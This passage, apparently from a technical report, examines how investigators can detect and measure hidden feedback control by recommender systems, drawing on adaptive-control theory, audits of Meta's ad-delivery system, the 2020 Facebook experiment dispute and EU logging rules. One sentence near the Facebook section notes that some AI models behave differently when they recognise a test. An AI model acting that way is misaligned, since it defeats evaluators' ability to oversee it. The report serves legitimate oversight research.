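The main test used a simulated platform with 2,000 users and 1,000 items on four topics. Users rated an item one point higher if its topic had appeared in any of their last three recommendations. For one user and one topic, the true average rating was about 4.76 with a recommender that learned from ratings and 4.65 with one that chose at random. The adjustment formula gave 4.68 and 4.58 in one calculation, and 4.74 and 4.61 in another. All four estimates were slightly low, but the gaps between the recommenders, 0.10 and 0.13, were close to the true gap of 0.11.

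These estimates assumed that users remembered one step, although the simulated users remembered three. With the correct memory length, the formula failed because 751 steps of data did not cover every combination of history and topic. When data are scarce, assuming too short a memory can therefore give a better estimate than assuming the correct length. In further simulations with 256 samples, the short-memory method had smaller errors than a more general method when there were many variables relative to the number of samples, even if longer-lasting effects were strong.

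The study's only real data were American avocado sales between 2015 and 2018, with price as the action and the number sold as consumption. The simplest model implied that a high price cut sales by about 15% compared with a low one. Cheng and colleagues had no experiment to check this figure against, and they did not apply the method to records from a real digital platform.

### Recommender feedback in a table of ratings

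Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) used even less data in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They estimated a recommender's influence from a single table of users' ratings, with no dates and no record of what the system had recommended. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, because any rating could reflect either the user's own taste or a recommendation.

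They assume that the recommender repeatedly fills gaps in a user's ratings by looking at similar items, and that users accept a constant share α of its suggestions. They also assume that these effects are too weak to overwhelm the users' original tastes. The method then breaks the table into independent patterns of taste, such as a tendency to like both of two genres, and measures the strength of each. If a pattern had strength s before any recommendations, its strength in the observed table is

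s / (1 − αs²)

With α = 1, feedback turns an original strength of 0.099 into 0.1, 0.618 into 1, and 0.951 into 10. It barely changes weak patterns but greatly amplifies strong ones. The method reverses this amplification, then compares the corrected ratings with the observed ones. A dataset's score is the fraction of its ratings that deviate noticeably from a straight-line relationship between corrected and observed values.

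| Dataset | Known source of feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes, two sets | None | 0.049 and 0.039 |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | No counts or item-based recommender | 0.107 |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | Users saw how popular each item was | 0.151 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 0.266 |
| MovieLens, three sets of increasing size | Recommender | 0.283, 0.303 and 0.382 |

The comparison between the two MusicLab datasets is the best evidence that the score measures something real. Both had 48 items and about 7,000 users, and the score was higher when users could see download counts. But even when they couldn't, the score was 0.107, more than twice as high as for either set of jokes, so the score can't be taken literally as the fraction of ratings that a recommender affected.

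Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues attribute the rising MovieLens scores to recommendations accumulating over time, but the three datasets also differ greatly in size. They suggest that Netflix scored lower than MovieLens because its recommendations better matched users' true tastes, but its score could also have been lower because users mostly ignored the recommendations.

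These scores are at most evidence of influence. The ratings in a single table have no order in time, so they can't show whether a variable returns to a given level after a disturbance. The model also allows only self-reinforcing feedback. A recommender that kept steering each user back toward a fixed mix of genres would violate its assumptions, so the method is unsuitable for finding setpoints.

### Conditions for runaway loops

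In several papers, Anton Khritankov and colleagues studied when a "hidden feedback loop" arises in a system that retrains on data it has influenced. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a website that estimates house prices. Each buyer or seller consults the estimate with probability p. Those who consult it choose a price near it, with a spread that depends on a parameter s, and the others keep the original price from a dataset of Boston homes. The model regularly retrains on the most recent prices.

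When most people followed the estimates closely, the model's measured accuracy rose toward 100%, because its estimates increasingly influenced the prices it was predicting. Khritankov proposes a checklist based on this result. Developers should first ask whether the system receives data from people who rely on its predictions, then whether p might exceed 0.5 while s is below 1. Once the system is running, they can also monitor a simple baseline model, whose accuracy should not improve over time.

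These thresholds are only rough guides. With p at 0.75, a linear model's accuracy approached 100% only when s was below 1.25, while a more flexible model's did so only when s was below 0.5. A market that became more predictable for other reasons could also trigger the accuracy check. Khritankov notes that the checklist still needed testing on real systems. His later paper, *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems* (Khritankov, 2023), proves sufficient conditions for such a loop and gives a procedure for measuring them.

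Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, simulated recommenders that learn by trial and error. In their model, a user's interest in an item grows slightly after each click on a recommendation and shrinks after each ignored one. They say a feedback loop exists if the user's interests move away from their starting point without limit. Random noise in those interests did not prevent such a loop, but occasional loss of interest limited it. If a user's interest in an item reset completely in 1% of steps, the paper's formula would cap its average at about 0.5, where initial interests range from −1 to 1.

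Even a recommender that chose items at random, without reacting to users, produced a feedback loop by this definition, though a weaker one. The loop arose because users became more interested in whatever they clicked on. An investigator who observed runaway interests could therefore conclude that exposure influences users, but not that the AI system was responding to them.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, describe repeated retraining as a process that transforms the distribution of a model's errors at each step. They prove conditions under which the errors eventually shrink to zero, as in the house-price example, or spread without limit. If the distribution instead settles at a constant width, the data stop changing, as they often would with a working controller. They tested the theory on two synthetic datasets.

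### Testing detectors on declared controllers

A detector should be able to find a controller whose existence and target are already known. Budget-pacing software for online advertising is a convenient test because the advertiser chooses the target. An investigator could run many campaigns with different budgets, then ask an analyst to estimate each budget from the records alone. The investigator could also include campaigns with fixed bids for comparison, since a good detector should find no feedback in them.

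The records would have to be detailed enough to distinguish feedback control from a budget limit. Suppose two campaigns each have a budget of $240 a day. Pacing software spends $10 an hour in one of them, while the other spends $20 an hour at a fixed bid and stops at noon when the money runs out. Both spend exactly $240 every day, so an analyst with only daily totals might attribute control to both. Hourly records would show that only the paced campaign changes its bid when competition drives prices up or down.

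Meta's Variance Reduction System is a much larger test case. According to the US Justice Department, Meta's algorithms delivered housing advertisements to audiences that differed in sex and estimated race or ethnicity from the users the advertisers had made eligible to see them. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta developed the system to reduce this difference. For example, if women make up 50% of the eligible users but 58% of those who have seen the advertisement so far, the system should shift delivery toward men. The monitored variable is the difference between the two groups, and the setpoint is zero.

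The settlement also set targets for the share of advertisements whose difference, or "variance", stays below certain limits. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as independent reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse verified that Meta had met the targets for both sex and estimated race or ethnicity for January to April 2023, as Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) also reports. Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight* reported that a court would oversee the system until June 2026.

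A later Guidehouse report covers the period from September 2023. For estimated race or ethnicity, 81.3% of the housing advertisements in one group had a variance of at most 10%, and 58.8% had a variance of at most 5%. The targets appear to have been 80.1% and 56.8%. If so, Meta met both narrowly, perhaps because engineers adjusted the system until it just complied. Those adjustments would form a second, slower feedback loop around the automatic one.

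These figures show that audiences stayed within a range, but not that the system kept them there. If 75% of the advertisements would have had a variance below 10% without the system, it made little difference. To measure the system's effect, an investigator needs to know what happens when it is off. Even Guidehouse did not have disaggregated data for the period, so it supplemented its analysis with a synthetic dataset representing ten days of delivery.

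Outsiders may be able to make this comparison. Advertisers must declare when an advertisement concerns housing, credit or employment, and the system then manages its delivery. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), other advertisers can also choose one of these labels if they want the system to adjust their audience. An investigator could therefore buy pairs of identical advertisements and label one of each pair at random, provided that the label changes nothing else about delivery. Pictures that appeal more to men or to women would supply the disturbance.

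Suppose switching the picture changes the share of women in the audience by 20 percentage points without the label but only 4 points with it. This would be strong evidence that the system responds to the imbalance and corrects it. The investigator would have to keep each campaign's budget fixed, because an advertiser who checks their own campaigns for skew and shifts money between groups of users, as discussed in *Into the Unknown*, would be another controller acting on the same variable.

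Outsiders often have to infer users' demographics, which makes skew in ad delivery harder to detect. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) used simulations to study how errors in these inferences affect audits. When both the skew and the sample were small, the errors made real skew look statistically insignificant. Correcting for known error rates made small skews detectable again.

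Effective control makes this problem worse by shrinking the skew an auditor is trying to measure. Suppose an auditor assigns 20% of the people in each of two groups to the wrong group. A true difference of 5 percentage points then appears as 3, and the auditor needs nearly three times as many observations to detect it. Meta's system also relies on estimates of race and ethnicity, which it derives from surnames and locations and deliberately makes less precise to protect privacy. An auditor who infers race and ethnicity differently therefore measures a slightly different variable from the one the system controls, and may find skew that the system cannot detect or correct.

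## What can be inferred when the AI system and its environment adapt to each other?

Most methods described so far assume that the agent's rule and the users' habits stay fixed while an investigator gathers data. In a deployed system, both may change. Companies retrain recommenders on recent logs, and people get used to what recommenders show them. Such changes can reveal a feedback loop if only the agent adapts, but can hide one if users adapt at the same time.

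### When only the agent learns

A self-tuning regulator is a controller that estimates a model of its environment from its own records and adjusts its gain as its estimates change. *On Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström and Wittenmark, 1973) analyses one for an environment with constant but unknown parameters. This regulator fits a model by least squares, then applies the rule that would keep y as steady as possible if the model were correct.

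In the running example, the gain that makes usage steadiest is a/b = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, where a is the share of a deviation that habit carries over. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that b is 1. At the end of each period, it estimates the habit share from its logs under that assumption and uses the estimate as its next gain, since a/b equals a when b is 1. When the gain is K, the estimate is 0.9 + 0.5K, so the gain rises from 0 to 0.9, then to 1.35, and so on toward 1.8.

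| Period | Gain K | Persistence of usage | Days needed at this gain and at the next to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 271 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.225 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1.575 | 0.113 | 4,900 |
| 5 | 1.688 | 0.056 | 19,800 |

The agent settles on the correct gain even though its model is wrong. It estimates the habit share as 1.8 and the action effect as 1, both twice the true values. Åström and Wittenmark proved more generally that if the estimates converge, the regulator follows the rule an engineer would compute from the true parameters, even though the least-squares estimates are biased. An investigator with access to such an agent's internal model therefore could not treat its estimates as facts about the users.

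While the agent is learning, each new gain acts like a deliberate switch of controller. Comparing the first two periods gives b = (0.9 − 0.45)/0.9 = 0.5 without a probe. But each change in the gain is half the size of the one before, and the number of days needed to detect it soon quadruples from one period to the next. Once the agent has settled, persistence is zero, as it would be if users had no habits and the content had no effect. An investigator who starts recording then has missed the informative periods.

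### Drift and bursts

The agent's own logs also become less informative. Suppose it now estimates both a and b from its last three months of logs, during which its action was always −1.8 times usage. As with the original agent's records, it cannot use these logs to separate habit from the effect of content. Small errors can therefore gradually move the estimates from the true values, 0.9 and 0.5, to another pair that fits equally well, such as 0.09 and 0.05, without changing the gain.

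Once the agent's estimates have drifted to 0.09 for the habit share and 0.05 for the effect of content, an ordinary estimation error can destabilize usage. If an error of 0.11, which is typical for three months of daily data, raises the estimated habit share to 0.2, the agent sets its gain to 0.2/0.05 = 4. Each deviation in usage then returns the next day with the opposite sign and 1.1 times the size, so the swings grow. The change of gain also breaks the fixed relationship between action and usage, so the agent can again use new logs to separate habit from the effect of content. It corrects its estimates, usage settles, and the drift can begin again.

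Engineers call these episodes bursts. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several well-known estimation algorithms can produce them, and recommended input signals that vary at many frequencies as a remedy. According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson attributed bursts in systems with random disturbances to reference signals that are not persistently exciting.

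A burst can also follow a long period in which control looks perfect. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives a simple case in which the controller's model omits a constant push on the environment. The controller tries to hold y at 1, the true carried-over share without control is 1.5, and the push is 0.9. The loop settles with y exactly on target, but the controller's estimate of the share settles at 2.4 because it includes the push. With the same settings and a push above about 0.95, this resting point becomes unstable. Then y stays near its target for a while, swings widely, and returns as the swings pull the estimate back down.

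The environment itself can also drift unnoticed. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, explains that when signals vary too little, the true parameters can change in ways that don't affect the prediction errors. The estimator is "blind" to this drift, and a burst of errors follows when the signals change enough to expose it. Tsakalis proves this for a broad class of algorithms by constructing a worst case:

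1. The signals vary richly, and the estimates approach the true parameters.
2. The signals stop varying while the true parameters move to the far end of their possible range.
3. A large signal arrives in the direction where the old estimates are most wrong.

The size of the resulting error depends on how far the parameters can move, even if they move slowly. In the running example with K = 1.8, the habit share could fall from 0.9 to 0.45 while the action effect fell from 0.5 to 0.25. Persistence would stay at zero throughout, so neither the agent nor an outsider with the same records would notice the change.

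Bursts briefly make the records informative, but a pattern of long calm periods with occasional wild swings is not enough to show that a learning controller is present. Åström shows that a linear system with no controller can produce the same pattern if its coefficient fluctuates at random. Extreme values occur far more often in its output than they would under a normal distribution, and the variance is infinite if the fluctuations are strong enough. Users whose habits vary with passing fads might behave like this. An investigator therefore also needs records of the agent's actions, to see whether its response to usage changed before each burst.

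### Agents that probe in order to learn

An agent can keep gaining information by deliberately varying its actions. This is the idea behind dual control, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced around 1960. A dual controller chooses each action both for its immediate effect on y and for the information it will provide.

Suppose the recommendation agent has a gain of 1.2 and does not know b. If it learned b, it could raise its gain to 1.8 and reduce the variance of usage from 1.10 to 1.00. An experiment with a probe of standard deviation 1 takes about a month and adds 9 squared minutes of deviation in total. The daily reduction of 0.1 squared minutes would offset this in about three months. The experiment is therefore worth doing if the agent will run for years, but not if its task ends next month.

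An exact dual controller would make this calculation at every step, taking into account everything it might learn later. This requires too much computation for all but very simple problems, so practical systems usually add some exploration and reduce it as their estimates become more certain. Caution alone works less well, because an agent that responds weakly whenever its estimate of b is uncertain learns little from those responses, and the estimate may stay uncertain indefinitely.

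An outside observer can use a system's exploration as a probe, and the timing of that exploration may also be informative. A system that explores more after its environment changes, then settles on a new rule, shows the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. Exploration at a constant rate is much weaker evidence, because a designer could have added it to a fixed rule.

### When the users change as well

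Suppose an investigator has records from two periods. In the first, the agent's gain is 0.4 and usage has a persistence of 0.7. In the second, the gain is 1.2 and the persistence is 0.3. Persistence equals a − bK, so

0.7 = a₁ − 0.4b

0.3 = a₂ − 1.2b

where a₁ and a₂ are the habit shares in the two periods. If the users stayed the same, a₁ equals a₂, and subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 0.5. If they changed, it gives only

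b = 0.5 + (a₂ − a₁)/0.8

| Habit share in the first period | Habit share in the second period | Action effect b |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

All four rows fit the records. In the bottom row, content has no effect, and users happened to become more self-correcting just as the agent became more active. Gustavsson and colleagues' result that switching controllers can identify a loop does not apply, because it requires the environment to stay the same under each controller.

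Observing more periods would not solve the problem. Each period adds one equation but also a new unknown, that period's habit share, so the unknowns always outnumber the equations by one. If b also changes, each period has two unknowns and one equation.

A probe supplies the missing equation by measuring b directly, but the experiment has to finish before conditions change again. By the earlier sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a b of 0.5 in 1,000 observations requires a probe with a standard deviation of about 0.18. With one observation a day, the standard deviation has to be about 1 if conditions change every month and about 2.1 if they change every week.

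Monitoring is therefore more disruptive when conditions change quickly, because the investigator needs more experiments and each one adds the same 9 squared minutes of deviation. With K = 1.2, continuous probing would raise the variance of usage by about a quarter if conditions changed monthly and would more than double it if they changed weekly.

### When people respond to the policy itself

Users' habits are unlikely to change at the same moment as the agent's gain unless one change caused the other. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that we should expect such linked changes in economic policy, because people take the government's policy into account when they make decisions. A relationship that economists estimate under one policy may therefore not hold under another. For example, low unemployment may have gone together with high inflation in the past. But if a government deliberately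 raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms will come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the old relationship may disappear.

A similar problem arises in control engineering, where a model of an environment may be valid only for a restricted range of controllers (Anderson, 2005, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*). An adaptive algorithm that relies on such a model can therefore recommend a new controller that falls outside this range and makes the loop unstable.

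In the running example, suppose that a strongly corrective feed gradually weakens users' habits, so that

a = 0.9 − 0.25K

With K = 1.2, the habit share is 0.6. An investigator who probes the agent's action will correctly find that a is 0.6 and b is 0.5. They then predict that, without the agent, a lasting push of one minute a day would move usage by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 minutes. This is right at first, but once users have returned to their old habits, the same push moves usage by 10 minutes.

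Comparing two gains would also be misleading. Persistence is now a − 0.5K = 0.9 − 0.75K, so once users have adjusted to each gain, the comparison gives 0.75 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.25 comes from the change in users' habits. At the extreme, b could be zero and the habit share could be 0.9 − 0.5K. This would fit the two periods in the earlier example and any number of further periods with other gains, even if the company had chosen the gains by coin toss. Random switching rules out an unrelated trend in users' habits, but it can't show whether the gain works through each day's content or by changing those habits.

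Which of these an overseer needs depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to ban the agent wants to know how much its presence steadies usage in the long run, so 0.75 is more relevant. Someone predicting what a more gripping feed would do tomorrow needs 0.5.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the same problem in machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model again. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data depend weakly enough on the deployed model. How weak this dependence must be is determined by the shape of the loss function.

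Suppose the recommendation agent has the correct value of b, 0.5. After each period, it measures the current habit share and sets its gain to a/b, as if users would not react. If its current gain is K, its next gain is 1.8 − 0.5K. Starting from 0, the gain goes to 1.8, 0.9 and 1.35, and eventually settles at 1.2. If users reacted more strongly, with each unit of gain lowering their habit share by 0.6, the next gain would be 1.8 − 1.2K, and the gain would swing more and more widely.

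At the stable point, the gain stays at 1.2, the habit share at 0.6 and persistence at zero. An investigator who starts observing then could reasonably conclude that neither the agent nor its users adapt, although each would change if the other did.

### Experiments on people and adaptive machines

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three online experiments on mutual adaptation, each with 20 participants. Participants moved a cursor between −1 and +1 to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor position, h, and on a machine's action, m, which participants could not see. The machine had its own cost function to minimise, which was lowest when h and m were both zero.

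In the first experiment, the researchers varied only how fast the machine adapted; the costs on both sides stayed the same. When the machine did not adapt, it kept m at −0.2, and people settled near −0.2. At the fastest rate, it copied the cursor, so m always equalled h, and people settled near +0.2, where the bar was shorter. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) likewise reports that the speed at which an AI adapts changes the joint outcome. An investigator who infers a system's target from where its users settle could therefore mistake a change in learning speed for a change of target. The machine's preferred cursor position in this experiment was 0, but people did not settle there at either speed.

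Records of the settled behaviour would also reveal little about how people respond to the machine. At the slowest rate, m never varies, and at the fastest, it always equals h. The machine in the second experiment solved this with short probes:

1. It followed a fixed rule, with m a multiple of h, for a 20-second trial.
2. It followed the same rule with a constant added for another 20 seconds.
3. It divided the change in h by the change in m, which gave the slope of the person's response.
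4. It adopted the rule that would be best for it if people kept responding with that slope, and started again.

After each of the ten pairs of trials, the measured slopes agreed with what theory predicted for a person making the bar as short as possible. But the slope depended on how the machine behaved, so it was not a fixed trait of the person. Under the cost function that the researchers gave participants, the best response has a slope of +0.33 if the machine's action is constant, −0.2 if the machine copies the cursor, and −0.54 at the point where the repeated updates should settle. By the last pair, the measured slope was statistically indistinguishable from −0.54, although the cursor positions still differed from their predicted values.

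This is an example of the Lucas critique that plays out over minutes. If someone measured how people respond to a machine that always takes the same action, and used the result to predict how they would respond to a machine that copies them, even the direction of the prediction would be wrong.

In the third experiment, the machine changed how strongly it reacted to the cursor from one trial to the next, then adjusted its rule in whichever direction improved its own objective. Over ten pairs of trials, people's actions moved from about +0.2 to close to 0, the machine's optimum. This left people with a taller bar, even though they were still responding optimally to the bar they saw. When Chasnov and colleagues tested nine different optima for the machine, people's actions shifted to match them.

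The machine in this experiment comes close to being a hidden controller. It brought people's behaviour to an undisclosed level without estimating what they wanted. However, the conditions were much simpler than those of a deployed system. Sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and participants had a single instruction and one number to minimise. The results also held for some cost functions with a different mathematical form. But app users have many aims that nobody can write as a formula, and they may take months to adjust.

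### Assumptions that make inference possible again

Chasnov and colleagues could measure a changing response because they repeated a short experiment many times. An investigator could do the same with an app, for example by running a month-long probe several times a year and estimating b each time. This assumes that b and the users' habits stay constant during each probe, and that the probe itself does not change them. The second assumption may fail if users notice that their feed has become erratic and start to treat it differently.

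If one side adapts much faster than the other, the investigator can treat the slower side as fixed for a while. Suppose the habit share a depends on the gain K as a = 0.9 − 0.25K, but users take a year to adjust, and the company cuts the gain from 1.2 to 0.4. Persistence immediately rises from 0 to 0.4, because the habit share is still 0.6. Dividing this rise by the change in gain gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, the effect of content. A year later, the habit share has risen to 0.8 and persistence to 0.6. Dividing the total rise in persistence by the change in gain now gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, the combined effect of content and changing habits. The investigator needs about 90 days of data on each side of the cut to detect the immediate change, so the method works only if habits barely change in that time.

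Slow change can also help when the two sides adapt at similar speeds, provided that the investigator can set an upper limit on how much has changed. If the habit share cannot have moved by more than 0.08 between the two periods with gains of 0.4 and 1.2, the equation for b puts the action effect between 0.4 and 0.6. Showing that the habit share fell by less than 0.4 is enough to rule out the possibility that content has no effect. The evidence for such a limit has to come from outside the records. The limit also has to apply to the total change rather than just its rate, because the result from Tsakalis shows that small changes can add up unnoticed over a long period without excitation.

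Some changes repeat regularly. For example, users' habits may differ between weekdays and weekends. In *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation*, Okajima (2026) shows how to identify an environment that changes with a known period. For a weekly cycle, the analyst splits each signal into seven channels, one for each day, and sets every channel to zero except on its own day. The rearranged system has constant parameters, so the analyst can apply standard methods and then recover the parameters for each day of the week. In simulations, this worked even for environments that would be unstable without their controller.

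The method requires a recorded outside signal, such as experimental changes in the setpoint, and a pattern that repeats exactly. It also assumes that the controller responds with a delay, whereas the recommendation agent responds to usage on the same day. It does not help with gradual adaptation to the agent, because that adaptation never returns to its starting point.

Disclosed gains, as in Woo's study of leveraged funds, do not solve the problem either. Other influences must not change in step with the agent's gain, and this condition fails when users adjust their habits to that gain.

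The remaining option is a comparison group that has not adapted. When a company launches the agent, it could choose some users at random and never expose them to it. In the example where a = 0.9 − 0.25K, these users would still have a habit share of 0.9, whereas users accustomed to the agent would have a habit share of 0.6 if the company switched the agent off for a week. The difference measures how much the agent has changed people's habits, and calculating it requires both groups. This assumes that the groups do not influence each other, for example by sharing videos, and that what each group receives stays the same during the study, or at least that the investigator knows how it changed.

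### The dispute over the 2020 Facebook experiment

Researchers disagreed over that last assumption after a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the usual algorithm. Users with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that the usual algorithm was limiting it.

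Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original article had not taken these changes into account. According to them, the changes systematically reduced the misinformation reaching users who had kept the usual algorithm. Readers might therefore have credited Facebook's ordinary algorithm with an effect that was partly due to the temporary changes.

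The two groups used the platform over the same months, so the difference between them is still a valid estimate of the algorithm's effect during those months. The criticism matters when someone applies the result to other times. Suppose the recommendation agent normally has a gain of 0.4, but the company raises it to 1.2 during an experiment. Usage then has a persistence of 0.3 with the agent and 0.9 without it, a difference of 0.6. In an ordinary month, the difference would be only 0.2. A report that gave 0.6 as the effect of "the agent" would therefore overstate the effect of the version most people use.

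Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the original study's independent rapporteur, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The original researchers published a reply alongside the criticism.

Bagchi and colleagues also raised the more general possibility that a platform under study could change its algorithm to improve its image, according to University College Dublin, a co-author's university. Researchers have to register their plans for studies like this one in advance, so a company can know long beforehand what they will measure, and platforms don't have to announce significant changes to their algorithms. The emergency measures had an obvious purpose of their own, but if a platform did change its algorithm because it was being studied, the experiment would itself be one of the conditions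 to which the platform adapts. Evaluators have also found that some recent AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, so an experiment may alter the behaviour under study even if the company changes nothing.

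## What must an investigator see, record and be allowed to change?

An investigator with only usage figures can support much weaker claims than one who can also switch off the recommendation agent. Each level of access in the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | Strongest claim it can support | What the claim assumes | Main rival explanation left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
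| Usage (y) alone | None of the four | – | Usage returns to its baseline by itself |
| Usage and the agent's actions (u) | Reaction | Nothing outside the records drives both | The agent reacts, but its content has no effect |
| Dated version changes | Opposition | Users' habits did not change along with the version | Users became more self-correcting when the version changed |
| A randomised probe of the action | Opposition | Conditions stay the same during the probe | The agent controls a related variable, and usage follows it |
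| The ability to suspend the agent's actions | Adaptation | The suspension lasts long enough for the agent to adjust | Developers changed the agent's rule for another reason |

Records of usage and actions may show that the system influences users as well as reacting to them, if the action varies by chance or if there is good evidence of how far back users' habits reach.

A partial suspension can test whether the agent adapts. Suppose the company withholds the agent's changes from a random half of users, who get the usual mix of content. One unit of action now raises average usage by 0.25 minutes instead of 0.5. If the agent keeps its gain at 1.2, the share of a deviation that carries over rises from 0.3 to 0.6. An agent that adapts would raise its gain, and the investigator could see this by plotting its intended actions against usage. The increase may be modest. For the agent that minimises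 5.84 y² + u², the best gain rises only from 1.2 to 1.48, because the u² term penalises larger actions.

### Choosing candidate variables

The table assumes that the investigator already suspects daily usage. If the controlled variable is unknown, the investigator can start by listing what the system can detect, directly or through a related variable, and what its actions could plausibly change. Only variables on both lists are candidates. The training objective may also suggest candidates. For example, an agent rewarded for renewals may end up holding usage steady.

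Ranking the candidates by how strongly they correlate with the system's actions can put the controlled variable last. In Powers's experiment, the handle's correlation with the controlled cursor was only about 0.1, while its correlation with each of the other two cursors would be about 0.71, ignoring the sign, if the three disturbances were unrelated and equally large. A better approach is to look for variables that are steadier than they would be without the system, judging by records from before its launch or from a region where it does not operate.

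The controlled variable may also be a combination of measures, such as minutes per session or the total of viewing and messaging time. Twenty basic measures form 190 pairs, so an investigator who considers just one combination of each pair has 210 candidates in all.

### False alarms in a large search

If an investigator tests 200 variables at the 5% level and the system controls none of them, on average 10 will look controlled. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99.99%. Variables from the same app tend to move together, so the false alarms may come in clusters, with none in one search and 30 in another, but the average is still 10.

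A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 200 variables is then tested at 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The correction increases the data needed to detect an action effect of 0.5, using a probe of standard deviation 1, from 32 days for a single variable to about 81 days. The same probe can serve for all 200 variables.

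The investigator could instead search one period, then retest the variables it flags on a later one. If the search flags 10 variables by chance, retesting them at the 5% level gives an average of half a false alarm, and a 40% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. Retesting each at 0.5% lowers that chance to about 5%. This takes roughly as long as the Bonferroni correction, with 32 days for the search and 53 for the retest, and a variable that the system does control has only a 64% chance of passing both. In the first period, though, the investigator can try any number of combinations and time lags without counting them, as long as the later records aren't used until the list is final. Leaving about a month between the periods helps to keep them independent, since only 4% of a deviation remains after 30 days even if 90% of it carries over each day.

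Checking results on held-out records doesn't correct a test that makes the same error every time. Suppose the agent follows a slow schedule unrelated to a candidate variable, but both carry over 0.9 of each deviation to the next day. A standard correlation test treats the days as independent, so it greatly overestimates how much evidence they contain. At a nominal 5% level, it would flag 53% of such variables, or about 105 out of 200. If the test were repeated on a later period, about 55 of those would be flagged again.

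To find errors like this, the investigator can run the whole search on simulated systems that have no feedback but have the same persistence, weekly routines and holidays as the real records. If the search flags 105 of 200 variables in these systems, its threshold is too low. In this example, the correlation threshold has to be about three times the standard one to bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%. Purpose-built detectors need this check too, as the false alarms in Gower-Winter and colleagues' simulations show.

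If the agent personalises its content, an investigator can run a similar check on real records by pairing the agent's actions towards one group of users with the usage of another group. This removes any feedback through individual users, while holidays and news still affect both series. Any remaining link probably comes from such shared causes or from feedback through the app's overall averages.

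The investigator should also add a known controller to some simulations and check how often the search detects it. If the search misses it most of the time, finding nothing in the real system is only weak evidence that no controller is present.

### What the logs have to contain

Time stamps should be finer than the delay in the loop. If users respond within the hour, the investigator needs records every few minutes, from clocks that agree. If the clock used to record usage is ten minutes behind, a response that takes five minutes appears to come before its cause. Recording when the agent read each usage figure also helps, because the agent may be acting on figures that are several hours old.

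Logs should include actions the system considered but withheld. Suppose an agent sends a reminder to open the app only when someone's usage is low, and the company logs only the reminders it sent. Every entry then follows a low day, so the investigator can't compare low days with high ones. The reminders will also seem to work, because usage drifts back towards a user's baseline without them. If a tenth of the gap closes each day, a user who is five minutes below baseline will recover half a minute by the next day with no reminder. The log should also include the probability that the agent would choose each option.

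For each action, the log should also record the version of the model that produced it, the model's settings and the date the model was last retrained. If the company releases a version gradually, the log has to show which users received it and when.

If people can override the agent, an investigator needs separate records of what the agent proposed and what the app finally did. An employee who makes the feed more gripping whenever usage falls could produce the same final actions as the agent with K = 1.2. Without a record of the proposals, an investigator would attribute the employee's decisions to the AI.

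Other automated systems can cause a similar mistake. Suppose the feed agent and a notification system each respond to usage with a gain of 0.6, and one unit of either action has an effect of 0.5. Together they reduce the carried-over share from 0.9 to 0.3. If an investigator who doesn't know about the notifications suspends only the feed agent, the share rises to 0.6, and the investigator would mistake this for the users' natural habit.

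The EU AI Act requires logging mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

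For most systems, Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but not what each entry must contain, so a company could comply without recording withheld actions or the variable its system affects. An ordinary entertainment recommender is not on the high-risk list. Six months of records would be enough for the 140-day comparison of gains of 1.2 and 0.4, but a Granger test needs eight and a half years when the action varies by only 0.1. National authorities can request the logs, but the Act gives independent researchers no general right to see them and no right to alter a system.

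### Access under the Digital Services Act

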